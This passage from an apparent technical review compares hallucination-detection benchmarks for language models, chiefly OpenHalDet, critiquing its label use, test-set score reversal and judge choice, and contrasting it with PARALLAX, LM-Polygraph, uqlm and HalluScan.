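| White-box average | 0.690 | 0.659 | 0.650 | 0.658 |
| Best black-box detector | 0.719 | 0.693 | 0.625 | 0.627 |
| Best gray-box detector | 0.732 | 0.684 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Best white-box detector | 0.784 | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.757 |
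| EigenScore (white-box, no training) | 0.623 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.613 |

The best detector on every model was a trained probe, either SAPLMA or a similar one called MIND. But results varied widely between tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA had an AUROC of 0.93 for tool use and 0.67 for news summaries. No detector reached 0.70 on the summaries for any of the four models.

Some numbers suggest faults in the software or the tables. For Qwen3-8B, perplexity and length-normalised entropy have identical AUROCs on 13 of the 17 datasets. If the samples' probabilities are missing, OpenHalDet computes the entropy score from the original response alone, which gives the same ranking as perplexity. The gray-box average for this model therefore probably counts one detector twice on most datasets. The AUROCs of HaloScope, another white-box detector, match to four digits for the two Llama models on nine datasets.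 Each model generated its own responses, so a copying error is the most likely explanation.

In OpenHalDet, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.62, compared with 0.79 in the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues. OpenHalDet uses five samples instead of ten and a different entailment model, but its weighting of samples by probability may matter more. Long responses to the same prompt can have enormously different probabilities. If two samples have log probabilities of −40 and −50, the first gets more than 99.99 percent of the weight, and the entropy is close to 0 even if the two disagree. This could explain the results on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B, where responses contain step-by-step reasoning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.51 there, while length-normalised entropy reached 0.76 with the same samples.

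### What the detectors cost

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, using up to 100 responses from each of four datasets. The table shows some of the results. SAR is a gray-box method that gives more weight to samples that are close in meaning to the others.

| Detector | Extra tokens generated per response | Seconds per 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 4.5 |
| SAPLMA | 0 | 4.6 |
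| Verbalized confidence | 3 | 10.9 |
| Self-evaluation | 68 | 173.9 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 224 | 435.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 224 | 441.1 |
| SAR | 224 | 5.1 |

Generating the samples takes nearly all the running time of the methods that need them. Scoring is quick by comparison, so someone who already has the samples can try several of these methods in little extra time. The figure for SAR can't be the total time, because SAR needs the same five samples as length-normalised entropy. The figure probably leaves out the time to generate them.

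The times also leave out labelling the training data, which is the main expense of a probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT needed about 250 labelled examples to approach their best performance on TruthfulQA.

### Only some detectors train on labels

OpenHalDet splits each dataset into 60 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. Five white-box detectors (SAPLMA, MIND, SEP, PRISM and ICR Probe) train on correctness labels from the same dataset they are tested on. HaloScope uses these labels to choose its settings, and CCS uses them to determine which end of its scale means "hallucinated". EigenScore and all the black-box and gray-box detectors don't train on correctness labels.

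This lets the probes learn what errors look like in each dataset and how GPT-4o mini, which labels both the training and the test responses, tends to label them. The benchmark therefore can't show how much of the probes' lead comes from activations and how much from labels. EigenScore, which uses activations but no labels, did worse than the best black-box and gray-box detectors on all four models.

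The training also changes what some detectors learn from or predict. Originally, MIND learned without human labels and SEP learned to predict semantic entropy. OpenHalDet trains both to predict correctness, although its summary of methods still lists MIND as unsupervised.

The cost test suggests that the number of training labels can change which detector scores higher. It used at most 100 responses per dataset, which left about 60 for training the probes. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58 and perplexity's was 0.77. With all the data from the same four datasets, SAPLMA scored 0.73 and perplexity 0.67. Chance may explain part of the change, because the cost test had about 20 test responses per dataset.

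A fairer comparison would also test each probe on a dataset it was not trained on. It could use the probes' training labels for the other detectors, for example to train a classifier that combines several of their scores.

### Choosing the score direction after seeing the labels

OpenHalDet's main results include more than 1,100 AUROCs for individual datasets. Many are close to 0.5 but none is below it, which can't be luck. Li and colleagues explain in an appendix that they "fix the score orientation on the full test set" before computing confidence intervals, and that the main results follow the same rule. They therefore used the test labels to decide whether a high score means "hallucinated" or "correct". A detector with an AUROC of 0.30 would appear in the table as 0.70.

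Reversing a detector's scores when its AUROC is below 0.5 requires test labels, which someone using the detector doesn't have. It also makes useless detectors look better than chance, especially on small test sets. HumanEval, a set of coding problems, has 33 test responses for Llama-3.2-3B, and the published AUROCs are consistent with a split of 10 and 23 between the two classes. With that split, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.11, so reversing every result below 0.5 raises its average to about 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.59. Five of the 17 detector versions scored below 0.59. On TriviaQA, which has 1,964 test responses, the same rule would raise the average only to about 0.51.

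Trained probes learn the direction from their training labels, so they should rarely need the reversal. The reversal mostly helps weak detectors and untrained ones whose scores point the wrong way, so it partly offsets the advantage that probes get from training. OpenHalDet could easily fix this by choosing the direction on its existing validation set.

### One judge and one random seed

GPT-4o mini labels every response, including code and mathematics that a program could check exactly. It compares each response with reference answers, so it may reject a correct answer that the references don't cover. Li and colleagues describe the labels as scalable rather than certified by people.

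Dropping abstentions avoids having to decide whether "I don't know" is an error, but then a detector that flags every refusal as risky isn't penalized for it. Models may also refuse different questions, so their remaining test sets can differ in difficulty.

All the experiments use a single random seed. The confidence intervals, which cover ten detector versions on seven datasets, reflect only the choice of test responses. Some are still wide, such as the 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.87 for MIND's AUROC of 0.68 on HumanEval. New samples, new labels or retrained probes would add more variation, so differences of less than 0.01 between the family averages are too small to rank the families.

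### Two conflicting results on RAGTruth

In OpenHalDet, SAPLMA's AUROC on RAGTruth ranged from 0.70 to 0.78 across the four main models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.46 for SAPLMA and say that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, though their table also includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. The next table compares results for seven similar methods, most of which the two papers implement differently.

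| Detector | Trains on labels in OpenHalDet | OpenHalDet, Llama-3.1-8B | PARALLAX, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| SEP | Yes | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| MIND | Yes | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Perplexity or mean log probability | No | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | No | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Self-evaluation or P(True) | No | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The two experiments share little more than the name of the dataset:

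| Condition | OpenHalDet | PARALLAX |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Written by the model under test | RAGTruth's stored responses |
| Labels | GPT-4o mini | Human annotators |
| SAPLMA's input | One layer, the last available | Last token, with the layer chosen by cross-validation |
| Data split | 60 percent training, 20 percent test | 400 training and 100 test responses |
| AUROC below 0.5 | Reversed | Reported unchanged |

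Reversing the score explains little of the gap, since it would raise SAPLMA's 0.46 only to 0.54. Chance can't explain all of it either, because with 100 test responses the standard error near 0.5 is about 0.06, so 0.46 is compatible with a true value of 0.58 but not 0.78. Differences in probe training can't be the whole explanation, because the three methods that need no training also score much lower in PARALLAX.

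The most likely causes are the responses, the labels and the model, which affect every method. RAGTruth's human labels are for responses by models older than Llama-3.3-70B, so the detectors in PARALLAX apparently judged text that another model wrote. Manakul and colleagues found that token probabilities from a different model were much less informative. Mrykhin and Malykh report that probes are less sensitive to this change, so the labels may matter more for SAPLMA.

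A detector's score can also depend on the model. In OpenHalDet, SEP scored 0.74 on Llama-3.1-8B but 0.51 on Llama-3.2-3B. Li and colleagues ran some tests on Llama-3.3-70B, but not on RAGTruth, so the two papers have no RAGTruth results for the same model.

SelfCheckGPT may also have been at a disadvantage because of the sampling temperature. The appendix to PARALLAX gives a temperature of 0 for all text generation, which would make the ten samples nearly identical, but the main text describes random samples.

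RAGTruth itself probably doesn't explain the low scores in PARALLAX, since ReDeEP did much better on the dataset's human labels. To separate the possible causes, a researcher could have GPT-4o mini label RAGTruth's stored responses, train the same probe on each set of labels and test it on both. If the probe does well only on GPT-4o mini's labels, the labels explain the gap. If it fails on both, the next step is to replace the stored responses with responses from the model being probed.

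### What other tools let a user change

Other shared tools leave different choices to the user. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) began as a Python framework that collected uncertainty methods. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) turned it into a larger benchmark in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. The uqlm package, described in *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025), lets users score their own model responses. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tests every combination of six detectors, four models and three subject areas.

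| Tool | What a user can change | What is fixed or missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHalDet | Detector, dataset, model, stored layers | Labels for whole responses only |
| LM-Polygraph | Uncertainty method, task, method of turning scores into confidence | One automatic pipeline for checking claims |
| uqlm | Model, scorers, number of samples, judges, ensemble weights, grader | No test datasets and no hidden-state detectors |
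| HalluScan | Detector, model, subject area | One version of each detector, 50 questions per area |

LM-Polygraph covers eleven tasks, including translation, summarisation and checking claims in four languages. For each of its 29 methods, it lists the access level, the compute and memory required, and whether the method needs training data, so readers can compare trained and untrained methods separately. Its "white-box" group includes methods that use only token probabilities, so its group averages wouldn't match OpenHalDet's.

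Only seven of the 29 methods can score single claims. The simplest multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that express the claim, so it needs a record of which tokens those are. Vashurin and colleagues exclude sampling methods from claim scoring because the samples may not mention the claim. In the study of long answers, comparing claims with whole sampled responses gave some of the best results, which shows that this exclusion is unnecessary.

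LM-Polygraph also separates ranking from calibration. One of its methods sorts labelled responses into bins by uncertainty, then gives each new response a confidence equal to the average quality of the labelled responses in its bin. This makes scores easier to interpret, but all new responses in a bin get the same score, which can change AUROC.

With uqlm, a user can try different scorers on almost any chat model, but some settings can make a comparison unfair. The standard command generates new responses each time, so running it once for black-box scorers and once for token-probability scorers would test them on different text. A separate command avoids this by accepting stored responses. Another option changes the text under test by replacing the original response with one from the most probable group of similar answers.

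The package can also tune an ensemble's weights against reference answers. Unless the user supplies a grader, the model that wrote the responses also grades them. In one of the package's examples, that model is also a judge in the ensemble, so the tuning could give the judge more weight for making the same mistakes as the grader. Bouchard and Chauhan also give an example of a three-judge panel that includes the model that wrote the responses.

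HalluScan tests six detectors on four models and three datasets, but only 54 of the 72 combinations have an AUROC. The rest are missing because three of the models made no errors on the commonsense questions, which left nothing to detect. All four models are small, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and HalluScan labels their answers by automatically matching them with reference answers. The highest AUROC, 0.915, comes from one model's answers to 50 TruthfulQA questions. Across the four models, 93 percent of the TruthfulQA answers were wrong. That leaves an average of three or four correct answers per model, so the 0.915 may rest on very few of them.

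Over all 600 answers, self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by self-consistency at 0.638. But error rates varied by subject area, from 93 percent on TruthfulQA and 74 percent on search queries to 2.5 percent on commonsense questions. As a result, in about 87 percent of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer, the two answers come from different subject areas. A baseline that gave every answer the error rate of its area would have an AUROC of about 0.91, higher than all six detectors. When Cherif instead averaged the AUROCs of the separate combinations, self-consistency came first at 0.686 and self-evaluation fell to 0.627.

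Cherif also reversed the scores of three detectors after finding that they ranked answers backwards but, unlike Li and colleagues, named the detectors and discussed the change. For a detector that checks claims against retrieved documents, the reversal raised AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.38 to 0.62. Over all 600 answers, however, its AUROC was 0.454 after the reversal and would have been 0.546 without it.
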